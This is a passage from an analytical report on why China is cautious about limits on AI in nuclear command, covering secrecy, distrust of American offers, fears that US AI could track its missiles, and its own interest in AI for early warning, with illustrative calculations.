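China's long-range nuclear force was very small for decades, and the government protected it partly by refusing to disclose how many weapons it had. The Chinese expert writing for Brookings calls this "quantitative ambiguity". An attacker might locate 20 missiles and be confident of destroying all of them, but if China might have 25, he has to expect that five could survive and hit his cities. If China published the true number, he would know when he had found them all.

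Secrecy matters less to a larger force. The same expert explains that American detection had already improved so much that ambiguity alone was no longer enough, so China developed mobile and submarine-launched missiles. Yet the government has become more secretive as the arsenal has grown. In 2020, Xi signed a decree that tightened military confidentiality, including in exchanges with other armed forces, and Zhao interprets such measures as an attempt to keep enemies uncertain. Secrecy also has a drawback for China. Beijing does not disclose how many of its DF-26 missiles have nuclear roles, so American experts often assume that most of them do.

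The Lima promise required no disclosure, but if China agreed to limit AI in early warning or decision support, American officials would want to know which systems it had, what the software did and who checked its output. The answers could expose weaknesses in China's command system. Once Beijing had described its warning software, it would also find it harder to refuse questions about warhead numbers.

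In its white paper on arms control, China maintains that nuclear transparency should be voluntary and that openness about "intentions and policies" matters most. It calls its no-first-use pledge the most practical transparency measure. Rust (2025), a China analyst at the American advocacy group Union of Concerned Scientists, comments in *How Should We Read China's First White Paper on Arms Control* that more detailed transparency was never likely.

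China accepts intrusive inspections in other fields. By the end of 2024, international inspectors had visited Chinese sites 701 times under the Chemical Weapons Convention, and 508 of those visits were to civilian factories. The State Council Information Office also supports verification for a ban on producing nuclear explosive material and for the treaty against biological weapons. The chemical weapons treaty applies to all its members and bans the weapons outright, so its inspections do not expose a force on which China's security depends. An inspection of nuclear command would expose such a force, and if it revealed a weakness, China would have fewer weapons than the United States to fall back on.

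### Rules that might hold back Chinese technology

Beijing also suspects that rules on new technology are meant to keep China behind. In the white paper, the government complains about "discriminatory and exclusive rules" drawn up by blocs of countries and warns that these must not become "an excuse for sanctioning and suppressing other nations". It wants the United Nations to play the central role in writing the rules, and it opposes "deliberately created sci-tech barriers" to peaceful technology.

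An agreement on nuclear AI could raise this fear. If China signed a text declaring that poorly tested AI is too dangerous for nuclear warning systems, American officials might cite it to justify further restrictions on chips, or propose testing standards based on methods that American laboratories already use. But Washington has imposed its chip controls without any such text, so China's signature might make little difference. A simple ban on AI launch decisions would not restrict any technology China wants to develop. Common testing standards are a more serious concern because they might affect civilian companies as well as the military.

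The passage on military AI supports human control over "all relevant weapons systems" to "prevent unauthorized actions", but it does not mention nuclear command. A year after Lima, the government missed an obvious opportunity to publicize a promise that had required it to give up almost nothing. Officials may have wanted to avoid questions about what the promise required, or they may simply have been writing about military AI in general.

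### Whether it matters who makes the offer

Lawfare suggested that reactive devaluation, the discounting of an offer because a rival made it, might have contributed to China's caution in 2023. A clean test would require Chinese officials to receive the same text from Washington and from a neutral country under otherwise identical conditions, and the diplomatic record contains nothing close to that.

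The available comparisons add little support for the theory. The change between Geneva and Lima fits it, but more than the presentation may have changed. China declined the Seoul text even though South Korea was the host, which counts against the theory.

Distrust of American offers is much better documented. Zhao reports that almost all Chinese experts dismiss American self-restraint and support for arms control as manoeuvres to lure China into harmful policies. Some of this distrust could be bias, but it can also be reasonable to be suspicious of a rival's offer, because the offer may reveal something about the rival's capabilities. If Washington proposed to ban AI-enabled attacks on nuclear command, for example, a Chinese general might suspect that the Americans had found another way to attack it.

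A 2016 dispute over a radar shows how the same suspicion affects technical questions. The United States and South Korea had agreed to deploy THAAD, an American missile-defence system, in South Korea. According to Zhao, Chinese technical experts genuinely believed that its radar would help the United States intercept Chinese missiles. American experts generally disagreed. Each side concluded that the other was hiding its real motives, and political tension prevented the experts from working through the calculations together, which they still have not done.

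Having a neutral country propose the text might help if Chinese officials' suspicion comes from bias, but if they have reasoned their way to it, they will still ask who benefits, no matter who proposes the text.

### What Beijing may want instead

Even if the politics were easier, China might prefer having more weapons to accepting a limit. Chinese leaders have long believed that nuclear weapons earn respect. Deng Xiaoping said in 1988 that China would not have been a major power without its bombs and satellites, and Xi has called nuclear weapons a "strategic pillar" of great-power status. A person close to Xi told the Wall Street Journal that an inferior nuclear force could only lead to more American pressure. Many Chinese experts also concluded that Vladimir Putin's nuclear threats limited Western support for Ukraine. In Foreign Affairs, Zhao writes that Beijing regards Washington's recent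 caution over Taiwan as "proof of concept". If Beijing believes the build-up is working, it has a reason to reject arms control.

Trump may have been cautious for reasons unrelated to China's arsenal, such as his interest in business deals. Zhao also pointed out in 2024 that nuclear weapons did not protect the Soviet Union from sanctions, proxy wars or political pressure. These are good reasons to doubt Beijing's theory, but they don't show that Beijing doubts it. A belief in the value of a larger arsenal would explain China's refusal to discuss warhead numbers, but not a refusal to keep machines out of the launch decision, since a force under firm human control is no less impressive.

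A harsher interpretation is that China wants nuclear superiority. Richard Fisher, an American analyst quoted in Pacific Research Institute's *In the Age of AI, Will Machines Start a Nuke War?*, argues that the Communist Party supports arms control only for other countries. The article also claims that Xi rejected any agreement on AI with the United States, which is hard to reconcile with the Lima statement. A stronger argument is that China gains by waiting, even if it does not seek superiority. Its arsenal is growing, and in March 2026 it announced that it would "strengthen and enlarge" its strategic deterrent, so it can expect better terms in ten years than it would get today. The same would apply to military AI if Chinese leaders thought they were catching up.

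Zhao finds that Beijing expects the United States to keep larger and more sophisticated nuclear forces than China's. This makes it less likely that Beijing sees superiority as a realistic aim, but it could still be seeking parity or delaying an agreement until it can negotiate from a stronger position.

The interpretation most favourable to agreement is that China objects to how the United States behaves but would accept many of the limits themselves. The Chinese expert writing for Brookings supports this interpretation with a list of grievances. In the early 1990s China showed American nuclear scientists around its weapons laboratory and test site. The United States invited Chinese scientists to its Nevada test site in return, then withdrew the invitation. Later in the decade a congressional committee accused China of stealing warhead designs, which ended the exchanges between the two countries'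 weapons laboratories. In 2001 the Bush administration asked the organisers of a regular conference in California to drop strategic stability from the agenda. In 2018 Washington imposed sanctions on a Chinese military department that had supplied expertise for such dialogues.

This is one side's account, and the author does not assess whether the accusation of theft was justified, but it describes a period when China took risks to build trust and received little in return. The same author sees "no major obstacles" to a consensus that only humans should decide to use nuclear weapons. American conduct cannot be the whole explanation, because China has also declined texts that dozens of other countries endorsed. Nor does American conduct explain why Beijing would refuse to describe its forces to governments with which it has no such history.

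### The wish to look responsible

China's leaders also have a political reason to accept limits, because they want other countries to see China as a responsible nuclear power. In the white paper, the government describes its nuclear policy as the most "stable, consistent and predictable" of any nuclear state. It also takes credit for promoting the January 2022 statement in which the leaders of the five recognised nuclear states affirmed that a nuclear war "must never be fought". *White Paper on Arms Control in New Era Demonstrates Responsibility of China* (Guo, 2025), a Global Times commentary published the same day as the white paper, described it as proof of the country's conduct as a major power.

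China's nuclear reputation can constrain Beijing. Zhao argues in Foreign Affairs that China has staked that reputation on no first use and would face a strong international backlash, and questions at home, if it abandoned the pledge. He also finds that Beijing responds more to collective pressure and international norms than to demands from Washington alone, and that it has been more open to arms-control proposals involving all five permanent members of the UN Security Council. In such a group, China can accept a limit without appearing to give in to the United States.

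The pressure has weakened, though. All five are now strengthening their nuclear forces, so China has less reason to fear being singled out. Zhao adds that American coercion has made other countries more receptive to China's claim that Washington is the greater threat to stability, and some may come to welcome Chinese military power as a counterweight.

Reputation also gives Beijing little incentive to accept the stricter limits on AI. Any government can understand and praise a promise that humans will control nuclear weapons, but very few could tell whether China had restricted the software in its warning system. Beijing would therefore face the drawbacks of disclosing those restrictions and receive little more credit than it already got for its one-sentence pledge in Lima.

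## Fear that American AI could find China's missiles

Beijing's political objections would apply to almost any nuclear agreement with Washington. Some Chinese researchers also fear that AI in particular could help the United States find and destroy the missiles China needs for retaliation. Chinese strategists worried about American satellites and precision weapons well before they worried about AI, so part of the question is how much AI adds to those earlier worries.

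### The New York Times investigation

On 23 November 2026 The New York Times published an investigation by Chris Buckley, its chief China correspondent, into this fear. *China's military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Buckley reviewed more than 100 recent Chinese studies and interviewed experts and former American officials. The Chinese researchers warn that AI could help American forces detect, track and strike Chinese missiles faster.

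Gerald Brown, a former State Department analyst, said Beijing worries that the United States could strike quickly whenever a weapon leaves its hiding place or starts to move, according to *中國620枚核彈頭恐難保？*, a report on the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網. China's missile force is paying close attention to US Strategic Command's plans for AI. Chinese analysts also study how the American military uses AI to coordinate its conventional forces and choose targets.

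Sun Chenghao's comment to the newspaper was about retaliation, according to the longer quotation in 聯合新聞網, although La Nouvelle Tribune linked it to false data. He says China has to judge whether, in an extreme case, the United States could weaken China's ability to strike back by combining AI reconnaissance, precision strikes and missile defence.

The investigation is good evidence of what Chinese researchers write about, but weaker evidence of what China's leaders believe. The number of studies may also overstate how common the concern is, because a reporter who looks for papers about a danger will mostly find authors who take it seriously. As La Nouvelle Tribune points out, the investigation does not show that AI can already locate Chinese missiles, especially mobile or hidden ones.

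The underlying fear dates back to at least 2018. Jamestown Foundation's *Experts See Risk and Reward to Integrating AI in Nuclear Weapons* cites an article from that year by Zhang Yan of China's National Defense University, who argued that precise conventional weapons could threaten an adversary's nuclear forces. In 2019 another analyst wrote that America's growing ability to detect, track and attack missiles was weakening mutual vulnerability, the condition in which each side can retaliate against the other. A 2021 commentary in the PLA Daily added that swarms of drones might get through air defences and give an attacker "unilaterally assured destruction". Xi accepted the Lima statement three years later, so the fear evidently did not prevent him from agreeing to a narrow promise.

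### The 90-second scenario

Two researchers at the Academy of Military Sciences in Beijing wrote that the United States could shorten its nuclear decision process from the traditional 15 to 30 minutes to "90 seconds or less" by building AI and other technologies into its nuclear decision systems. The 90-second figure is the most widely reported one in the investigation.

The 90-second figure comes from a scenario rather than from timing an actual American decision, and press accounts of the study do not explain how it arrived at that number. The scenario also includes "other technologies", so the figure does not isolate what AI would contribute.

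According to Clubic, the change would affect the information that decision-makers receive before a launch order. Philip Reiner, who heads the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, told The New York Times that nobody is handing launch decisions to AI, but that AI will now shape all the information a leader uses to decide whether to launch. The United States could therefore reach the 90 seconds and still comply with the Lima statement.

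The comparison with 15 to 30 minutes is slightly odd, because that is how long a leader under attack would have. A president planning a surprise attack would have no such deadline, and speed would help mainly against targets that move.

*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) estimates that a submarine-launched missile on a low trajectory could cover 2,000 kilometres in ten minutes. If American commanders took 15 minutes to decide after spotting a missile truck, a truck driving at an illustrative 40 kilometres an hour could be almost 17 kilometres away when the missile landed. If they took 90 seconds, the truck would be within 8 kilometres, and the area where it might be would shrink by nearly four-fifths, assuming it can drive in any direction.

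A faster decision helps much less if the sensors detect the truck only once, since even an 8-kilometre miss is large. It also helps less if they track the truck continuously and can update the missile's target in flight. The 90 seconds are therefore a poor measure of the danger to China's missiles, which depends more on how well the United States can find and track them.

### Finding, tracking and destroying the missiles

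The weapons that are hardest to find on land are China's mobile launchers, which can move between tunnels, bridges and camouflage nets. Winter-Levy and Lalwani, in an essay for Foreign Affairs called *The end of mutual assured destruction?*, describe how AI could search for them. Software could combine satellite images, intercepted signals, reports from human spies and data from stealth drones and ground sensors, which analysts would otherwise have to compare much more slowly. (Lalwani worked on technology competition with China at the White House, according to 80,000 Hours, whose podcast interviewed both authors.)

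Satellites with synthetic aperture radar would be particularly useful, because radar works at night and through cloud. A few satellites would leave long gaps in which a launcher could move unseen, but a large constellation could watch almost continuously. Pimpale, a research fellow at the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, says the United States plans to launch the first satellite of such a constellation in 2028.

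An attacker already knows where silos are, so AI adds little to detecting them, but destroying one takes almost a direct hit. Pimpale expects better guidance to reduce the average error to a few metres, which would let an attacker use much smaller nuclear warheads. He estimates that such an attack might kill tens of thousands of people instead of millions, and argues that leaders might then be less reluctant to order it. The claim about leaders is the most speculative part of his argument, since nobody knows how a president would weigh tens of thousands of deaths.

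Submarines can hide anywhere in a large area of sea, but they sometimes leave a wake on the surface that radar satellites can detect. Satellites could also search with pulses of laser light, which Pimpale says can reach submarines within 200 metres of the surface in clear weather. Neither method would track a submarine continuously, so an attacker would need underwater drones to follow it. China has more reason to worry than the United States. It has six missile submarines of its main type, compared with fourteen American ones, and an expert at the University of International Relations in Beijing, cited by the Jamestown Foundation, says they perform worse than those of other nuclear powers.

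Missile defence alarms Chinese security experts more than any other American programme, according to the Chinese technical expert who wrote for Brookings. If a first strike destroyed most of China's weapons, the United States would need only a small number of interceptors to stop the rest. The expert cites Guo Xiaobing, a Chinese scholar, who noted that Golden Dome, the missile-defence system Trump announced in 2025, is the first that Washington has openly aimed at rivals of roughly equal strength. AI could make interceptors cheaper to design and build, and better tracking of China's missiles would leave fewer to intercept.

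### A worked example

A simple calculation shows how much tracking matters. Its numbers are illustrative and do not estimate the real forces of either country. Suppose that China has 100 mobile launchers and the United States tries to destroy all of them:

Expected survivors = 100 × (1 − chance of being tracked × chance of being destroyed if tracked)

If each of 100 launchers has a 0.5 chance of being tracked and a 0.8 chance of being destroyed if tracked, an attack destroys 40 on average and 60 survive. If AI raises the chance of being tracked to 0.9 and nothing else changes, the attack destroys 72 on average and 28 survive.

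Missile defence reduces both numbers further. If each surviving launcher fires one missile and American interceptors stop three-quarters of them, 15 of the 60 missiles get through, or 7 of the 28.

China could respond to the improved tracking by building more launchers. It would need about 214, up from 100, for 60 to survive. Or it could use decoys and camouflage to halve each launcher's chance of being tracked from 0.9 to 0.45, in which case 64 of the original 100 would survive.

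If both governments kept the Lima promise, the American president would personally decide whether to attack, but software could still find the launchers and guide the missiles. The chances of tracking and destruction would not change, so 60 launchers would still survive with the weaker tracking and 28 with the stronger. The limit that governments most often propose therefore does not address this fear. A rule requiring a long human review before any strike might give launchers time to escape, but the Lima statement does not set a minimum time.

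### Whether hiding would still work

The average number of surviving launchers can make an attack look safer than it is. Suppose the tracking system finds every launcher nine times in ten and otherwise fails completely, perhaps because China has jammed it. The expected number of survivors is still 28, but either about 20 launchers survive or all 100 do. A president who ordered the attack would accept a one-in-ten chance of facing China's whole mobile force.

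Winter-Levy and Lalwani emphasize this need for near-certainty. An attacker would have to destroy hundreds of targets on land, in the air and at sea at the same time, with no room for error, while the opponent tried to hide them. They doubt that AI can make an attacker that certain, but Pimpale thinks it could eventually do so for a country with a large lead in AI. The table lists the main arguments, mostly from these two essays.

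| Target or defence | How AI could endanger retaliation | How China could protect it |
|---|---|---|
| Mobile launchers | Radar satellites follow them day and night | Nets over roads, decoys, fewer radio signals, faster trucks, jamming and false data |
| Silos | Accurate missiles destroy them with smaller warheads | More silos, or launching before the attack lands |
| Submarines | Satellites detect them and underwater drones follow | Quieter submarines, jamming and patrols in defended waters near the coast |
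| Missile defence | Cheap interceptors stop the survivors | More missiles, and weapons that manoeuvre past the interceptors |

Chinese experts are divided too. The Jamestown Foundation cites a 2020 article in the Chinese *Journal of International Studies* that doubted drones would add much to the threat. Drones with conventional explosives cannot easily break a reinforced silo and have a shorter range than ballistic missiles. Mountains, caves and the size of the oceans would also make it hard to hunt launchers or submarines. The article argued that no country could deploy enough underwater drones to search a wide enough area.

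Much of the disagreement is about cost. Pimpale points out that if a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor that can stop it costs $10 million, the defender spends more than the attacker on every exchange. He expects AI-assisted research to cut the cost of military hardware by about 90 per cent by the mid-2030s. If an interceptor cost $100,000 and a missile still cost $1 million, stopping missiles would be cheaper than building them. But the argument assumes that the United States gets these savings and China does not. It also works better for interceptors and silos than for mobile launchers, because hanging nets over roads and building convincing fake trucks don't require advanced engineering.

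Winter-Levy and Lalwani have the stronger case for now, since cheap ways of hiding already exist and most of the hardware in Pimpale's scenario does not. They accept that this could change if AI started to improve extremely quickly. Their argument is less comforting for Beijing than for Washington, because the United States relies heavily on submarines, which are the best-hidden nuclear weapons, while China has fewer and they are easier to find. Chinese submarines could avoid straits that American drones might be watching by staying in defended waters close to home. In July 2026 China tested a long-range missile from a submarine, and such missiles make it easier to threaten distant targets from those waters.

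Chinese planners also cannot wait for the dispute to be settled. If they wrongly assume that China's missiles can stay hidden, China may lose its ability to retaliate, which is far worse than having bought more missiles than it needed. They therefore have good reason to prepare for hiding to fail, even if they think this is unlikely.

### The American lead in chips

America's lead in advanced chips makes it easier for Beijing to believe that American AI could find China's missiles. Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security told The New York Times that the lead adds to Chinese worries. 聯合新聞網 says China expects the lead to help the US military bring AI into its nuclear systems faster. A report to Congress on 18 November 2026 said that China's military was trying to obtain advanced chips from the American company Nvidia.

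Chips could affect the nuclear balance by letting the American military run software that searches intelligence data for launchers, and by helping its contractors design satellites and interceptors more cheaply. But these uses don't show that chips are the main constraint. Following a truck-mounted launcher in real time still requires enough satellites overhead, and more computing power can't make up for missing images.

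But outsiders can observe America's lead in chips much more easily than the performance of its secret tracking systems. A Chinese analyst who knows that the United States has better chips may reasonably guess that it also has better tracking, but has no good way to check. An older study by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that Chinese experts overestimated American military AI, sometimes because they relied on outdated or inaccurate projections of US spending. CSET compared this to the "missile gap", the Cold War fear in the United States that the Soviet Union was far ahead in missiles.

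*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues that the risks countries take with AI in their nuclear forces depend on both actual technological progress and what they believe about it. If Beijing believes that American AI will soon expose its launchers, it has reason to build more of them and to adopt AI for its own early warning, even if the belief is exaggerated.

American export controls may strengthen this fear. Even if US officials intend them to slow Chinese AI in general, Chinese officers could see them as an attempt to keep China's missiles vulnerable. This is an inference, as Chinese officials have not publicly linked the controls to the survival of their nuclear forces.

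### Whether Beijing would refuse limits or seek them

Beijing could decide to refuse limits while it is behind, because a freeze would preserve the American lead in tracking and missile defence.

China could also conclude that the weaker side benefits most from limits, because a country that cannot match American satellites or interceptors would be safer if Washington agreed to have fewer of them. Even a promise not to attack nuclear command systems, like the one Jiang Tianjiao proposes, would help China, because launchers that survive an attack are useless if they never receive an order to fire.

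China has sought limits on American military technology before. In the 1980s the Strategic Defense Initiative, an American plan for missile defences that included weapons in space, alarmed Chinese experts. The expert writing for Brookings says that China's diplomacy against weapons in space stems from this concern. Beijing wanted a rule that would mainly restrict the stronger country's technology. It has had little success with Washington, which is now considering interceptors in orbit as part of Golden Dome.

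Some Western specialists see this fear as an opportunity for diplomacy. Chatham House's *Xi and Trump won’t discuss China’s growing nuclear arsenal* (2026) recommended that the two presidents tell each other how they think AI could cause nuclear escalation, even if they could not discuss warhead numbers. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) suggests that agreements on nuclear uses of AI may have more potential than agreements on other nuclear or AI subjects. These are judgements about what might be possible, and neither paper provides evidence that Beijing wants to restrict the tracking of its missiles.

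The evidence suggests that this fear makes Beijing more likely to refuse limits, at least on its own forces. China is still enlarging its arsenal. A March 2025 study from the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies, cited by the Jamestown Foundation, argued that American use of AI in nuclear systems places higher demands on China's deterrent and will lead China to make its missiles more mobile and better at penetrating defences. The expert at Brookings, who is sympathetic to dialogue, also concluded that China needs a more credible deterrent. According to La Nouvelle Tribune, the New York Times suggested that the fear could make Beijing less open to limits on its arsenal.

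Most of this evidence concerns missiles and warheads, so it does not show how Beijing would respond to an offer to limit AI tracking. Washington is not publicly making such an offer. 聯合新聞網 reports that Trump, Xi and Putin did not discuss AI in nuclear weapons when they met in Shenzhen. Beijing could also ask for limits on the United States while refusing limits on itself, which is roughly its position on warheads.

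Such a request would be hard to negotiate. Pimpale argues that the leading country has no incentive to sign a treaty that would benefit only the lagging one. China may not want a general ban on AI tracking either, because some of its analysts hope to use cheap underwater drones to follow American submarines. A ban on tracking submarines would protect fourteen American missile submarines along with China's six.

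## China's own interest in AI for early warning

If China cannot count on hiding its missiles, it can try to launch them before an attack destroys them. This strategy, called early-warning counterstrike, would give even an exposed silo some value, but China would have to detect an attack, confirm it, brief the leader and send out his orders within minutes. This time pressure gives the Chinese military its own reasons to want AI in the warning system, whatever the country's diplomats and scholars think about limiting it.

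### The minutes available

The best public figures on China's warning system come from the Pentagon's latest annual report to Congress, the US Department of Defense's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People’s Republic of China 2025* (2025). China probably added two warning satellites in 2024 and early 2025, of a type known as Tongxun Jishu Shiyan or Huoyan-1. They fly in geosynchronous orbit, high enough to watch the same part of the Earth all the time, and probably carry infrared sensors. China's warning satellites can "reportedly" detect an intercontinental missile within 90 seconds of launch, and an alert goes to a command centre within three to four minutes. (These 90 seconds have nothing to do with the 90-second American decision that Chinese military researchers imagined.)

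Large ground radars can then detect the missiles from thousands of kilometres away and can probably corroborate the satellite alert. In December 2024 the military fired several intercontinental missiles in quick succession from a training centre, which the US Department of Defense takes as a sign that China can launch many silo-based missiles rapidly. The department thinks that more than 100 of the new silos now contain missiles and that China will keep practising early-warning counterstrike for the rest of the decade. Nearly all of these judgements are hedged with "probably" or "likely".

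Suppose an American missile takes 30 minutes to reach a Chinese silo field, and China needs five minutes to transmit an order and launch its own missiles. If the satellite alert arrives after four minutes, China's leader has 21 minutes to decide. But a radar that detects a warhead 4,000 kilometres from its target, travelling at 7 kilometres a second, gives about nine and a half minutes' notice. If the leader waits for the radar to confirm the attack, he has about four and a half minutes to decide. A missile from a nearby submarine might arrive in ten minutes, which would leave him one minute even if he acted on the satellite alert alone.

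AI could save time in two ways. It could speed up sorting data, preparing a briefing and passing on orders, which might save a minute or two. It could also make the satellite alert reliable enough for the leader to act without waiting for the radar, which in this example would save more than a quarter of an hour. The second is far more useful to a military that fears losing its silos, but it is also much more dangerous because it removes the radar as a check on the satellite alert.

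The amount of data China collects adds to its demand for AI. Saalman describes a growing radar network that reportedly includes over-the-horizon radars and radars for detecting low-flying cruise missiles, with regional command posts collecting and analysing the data. China also had more than 510 surveillance satellites by mid-2026, three times as many as in 2018, according to a US Defense Intelligence Agency report described in The Tribune's *China poses a serious threat to American space dominance* (2026). Most of these satellites do not watch for missile launches, but their images still need to be analysed. In 2024 a Chinese writer on the news site The Paper acknowledged that human analysts could not keep up with the satellite images needed to track stealth aircraft.

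### What Chinese researchers propose

The Chinese government openly says it is building early warning into its nuclear forces. Its November 2025 white paper on arms control lists "strategic early warning" and "rapid response" among the capabilities China wants, but the passage that Saalman quotes does not mention AI. For evidence of AI's role, outsiders have to rely on technical journals and military publications, and a proposal in these sources does not show that anyone has built the system.

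Much of the technical work is about cleaning up sensor data. Richter and Tom, in *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, cite three researchers who proposed in 2021 to combine several scans before declaring a target. The software predicts where a real object should appear next and checks that area, so a random blip is less likely to set off an alarm. Researchers linked to the Air Force Early Warning Academy studied what causes false alarms in infrared warning satellites and reviewed ways to suppress them. Any country with such satellites would want this work done.

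Other researchers want to combine data from different sensors. A team associated with the Korla missile test complex in Xinjiang designed a system that draws on several data sources to make missile detection faster and more automatic. Papers from 2017 and 2018 used AI-assisted models to fuse measurements from different sensors into a single assessment of whether an object was a ballistic missile. Combining data can compensate for noise in one sensor or keep the system working if another fails, but it can also make it harder for an officer to tell what each sensor detected.

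Saalman reports that an academic at Dalian Maritime University argued in 2022 that AI could make early warning more reliable and reduce the risk of misjudgement. A 2018 report from Tsinghua University's CISS similarly argued that when nuclear powers do not trust each other and cannot guess each other's intentions, better reconnaissance gives their leaders more credible information. It also warned that an arms race could push countries into deploying unsafe AI.

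Chinese writing about AI in command is more ambitious but less specific to nuclear weapons. Yuan cites Chinese authors who want AI to simulate an opponent's forces, predict how a battle will develop and speed up the cycle from observation to action. Yuan also cites a 2026 article in the Chinese journal *Military Digest* for the idea that generative AI could produce decision-support information without waiting for a commander to ask. A nuclear command post could use the same software, though these authors mostly have conventional battles in mind.

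The military also has an institutional reason to pursue AI for early warning. The PLA calls the shift to AI-driven warfare "intelligentisation", and Yuan describes it as a top priority of Xi and the Central Military Commission, tied to modernisation goals for 2027 and 2035. Chinese analysts hope it will let China "overtake on the curve", passing a stronger rival while the technology is changing. A general who offered to keep AI out of early warning would be giving up something useful and holding back a programme that Xi has ordered.

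### Safeguards that do not cost time

Saalman's *Fear of False Negatives* (2018) examined how Chinese researchers approached AI and nuclear weapons. Richter and Tom report that it analyzed 904 technical writings and found that Chinese researchers worried mainly about missed attacks (false negatives), whereas American military analysts worried more about false alarms. This made sense for a country with a small arsenal and little early warning, because a missed attack might have left China with nothing to fire. A false alarm would have been less dangerous, since China had no plan to fire on an alert.

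That finding is out of date, because China has since built the silos and satellites that could turn a false alarm into a launch. Later work is more mixed. Chinese researchers study false alarms in detail, but Richter and Tom find that they mostly propose technical remedies and rarely propose rules that would slow down a launch. Richter and Tom discuss selected papers and do not repeat the count, so they cannot show how far the balance of concern has shifted. The 2020 edition of *The Science of Military Strategy*, a Chinese military textbook, emphasises rapid response and keeping land-based missiles on high alert, and contains very little about false alarms.

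According to Richter and Tom, the director of an office in the Rocket Force's equipment research academy won praise for eliminating security measures that slowed down command and control. They do not specify the measures, which could have been cumbersome computer checks that protected nothing important or barriers against an unauthorised launch. In either case, other officers would have learned that removing delays was good for their careers.

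Some military writers do argue for restraint. An expert in the PLA Daily cited the false alarms of 1980 and 1983 to warn against automated retaliation. Zhou Bo, a retired senior colonel at CISS, wrote in 2024 that false alarms would become more likely if all the major powers raised their nuclear readiness, which Richter and Tom read as an indirect criticism of China's own posture. Clubic reported that two Chinese military institutes warned this year that AI could amplify false information and disrupt decisions throughout the chain of command. The warning at least shows that this worry exists inside the military as well as at universities.

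It is unclear whether China has the most important safeguard, the Russian and American rule that two independent detection methods must confirm an attack. It has the necessary equipment, since it operates both satellites and radars. Richter and Tom think it probably does not have the rule, because Chinese researchers emphasise speed and want to fuse the data from different sensors. They would change their minds if they saw evidence that the fused assessment was only advisory, that data from each type of sensor was assessed separately, or that leaders were discussing false alarms more. They find few such signs in Chinese journals.

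This is reasonable but fairly weak evidence. Engineers write about signal processing rather than launch procedures because that is their job. A command centre can also use both fusion and independent confirmation. It is therefore a plausible guess that the rule is absent, and Richter and Tom themselves say outsiders cannot judge this with high confidence.

### Why a better alarm can be more dangerous

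A simple calculation, with invented numbers, shows why AI is so attractive for early warning and why it could still lead to disaster. Suppose that on any day of a severe crisis there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of a nuclear attack. The warning system detects 99 per cent of attacks and gives a false alarm on 1 day in 1,000. Then:

Chance that an alarm is real = real alarms ÷ (real alarms + false alarms)

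In a million such days, there would be about 1,000 attacks. The alarm would sound for 990 of them, and there would also be 999 false alarms. An alarm would therefore be right about half the time, and no sensible leader would start a nuclear war on those odds.

Now suppose AI reduces false alarms to 1 day in 10,000, or about 100 in the same million days. About 91 per cent of alarms would then be correct, which is a large improvement for a general who fears losing his missiles. But in peacetime the chance of an attack is much lower, say 1 in 1,000,000 on any day, and only about 1 per cent of the same system's alarms would be correct.

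| Warning system | False alarms | Alarm is real in a crisis | Alarm is real in peacetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 day in 1,000 | About 50% | About 0.1% |
| Improved with AI | 1 day in 10,000 | About 91% | About 1% |
| Two independent original systems that must agree | 1 day in 1,000,000 | About 99.9% | About 50% |

The improvement could make an accidental war more likely because a leader may start to act on the alarm. The original alarm's mistakes do little harm if he ignores it because it is wrong half the time. But if he trusts the improved alarm enough to launch, every day of the crisis carries a 1 in 10,000 chance that he will retaliate against an attack that never happened.

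The leader also cannot know that the 91 per cent is correct. To be 95 per cent confident that false alarms occur on fewer than 1 day in 10,000, engineers would need about 30,000 days (roughly 82 years) without a false alarm. They can test the software on simulated attacks, but only on those that someone thought to simulate. A real crisis would bring conventional missile launches, jamming and perhaps deliberate deception, all of which could cause errors the software never made in peacetime. If the crisis pushed the false-alarm rate back up to 1 in 1,000, the alarm would again be right only half the time, but the officers briefing the leader would still believe it was right 91 per cent of the time. Shanahan similarly worries that AI throughout nuclear command may create false confidence in the information leaders receive.

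Two independent sensors would do much better than one improved sensor. Requiring both to agree would mean missing about 2 per cent of attacks instead of 1 per cent, but an alarm in a crisis would have a 99.9 per cent chance of being real. This only works if the sensors make different mistakes. If one in ten of the first sensor's false alarms also triggered the second, that chance would fall to 91 per cent, no better than with the single AI system. Fusing the sensors' data could easily introduce such shared errors.

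Keeping most warheads in storage in peacetime protects China somewhat against false alarms, regardless of how well its software works. A false alarm in peacetime would probably lead to a higher alert rather than a launch. The danger is greatest in a crisis, when the military has armed its missiles and a false alarm seems most believable. China would lose much of this protection if it started to keep armed missiles in its new silos permanently.

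### What is already in service

Outsiders know very little about how much AI China's warning system contains. Saalman lists radars, early-warning platforms and the H-6N bomber among the equipment in which China has integrated AI for decision-making and situational awareness. She relies partly on technical, media and industry reports because official sources leave so much out. A radar described as having AI might use it to filter out the echoes of birds or to warn commanders of an attack, and these uses would have very different consequences.

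China began automating parts of its nuclear command system before the current interest in AI. *Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications Systems of the People's Republic of China* (Cunningham, 2019) lists this among recent developments. Such automation does not necessarily involve machine learning, because a program can pass on an alert by fixed rules. Kania, in *Emerging Technologies in Future PLA Nuclear Command, Control and Communications*, thought that new technologies could make China more confident in its command system, which might be stabilising, but that complex and untested ones could also increase the risk of miscalculation.

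There is better evidence of research than of deployment. According to Clubic, the Rocket Force is studying how AI could help its missiles get past enemy defences, but that concerns the weapons, not the warning that would trigger their launch. The Jamestown Foundation notes that Beijing has been open about AI's military potential in general but opaque about specific plans for nuclear systems, which limits how well anyone can predict those plans from published articles.

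Secrecy can also lead to exaggeration. The Center for Global Security Research's *Continuity and Change in China's Nuclear Posture* (2026) finds that uncertainty about China's arsenal has led some American officials to make worst-case assumptions, which are possible but not necessarily the most likely. Claims about AI in China's early warning call for similar caution. China has the sensors, researchers and motive to use AI for this purpose, but nobody outside the country has shown that a Chinese AI system can issue a nuclear alert on its own.

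### What limits would cost the military

The military could accept a ban on AI launch decisions and give up almost nothing. In an early-warning counterstrike, a person still decides whether to launch after the warning arrives, and Richter and Tom think China is unlikely to maintain a system that retaliates automatically. Keeping nuclear warheads off uncrewed platforms would not affect early warning either. It might rule out a future option, since the Dalian academic lists autonomous nuclear delivery platforms among the things AI could improve, but there is little sign that the military depends on such platforms now.

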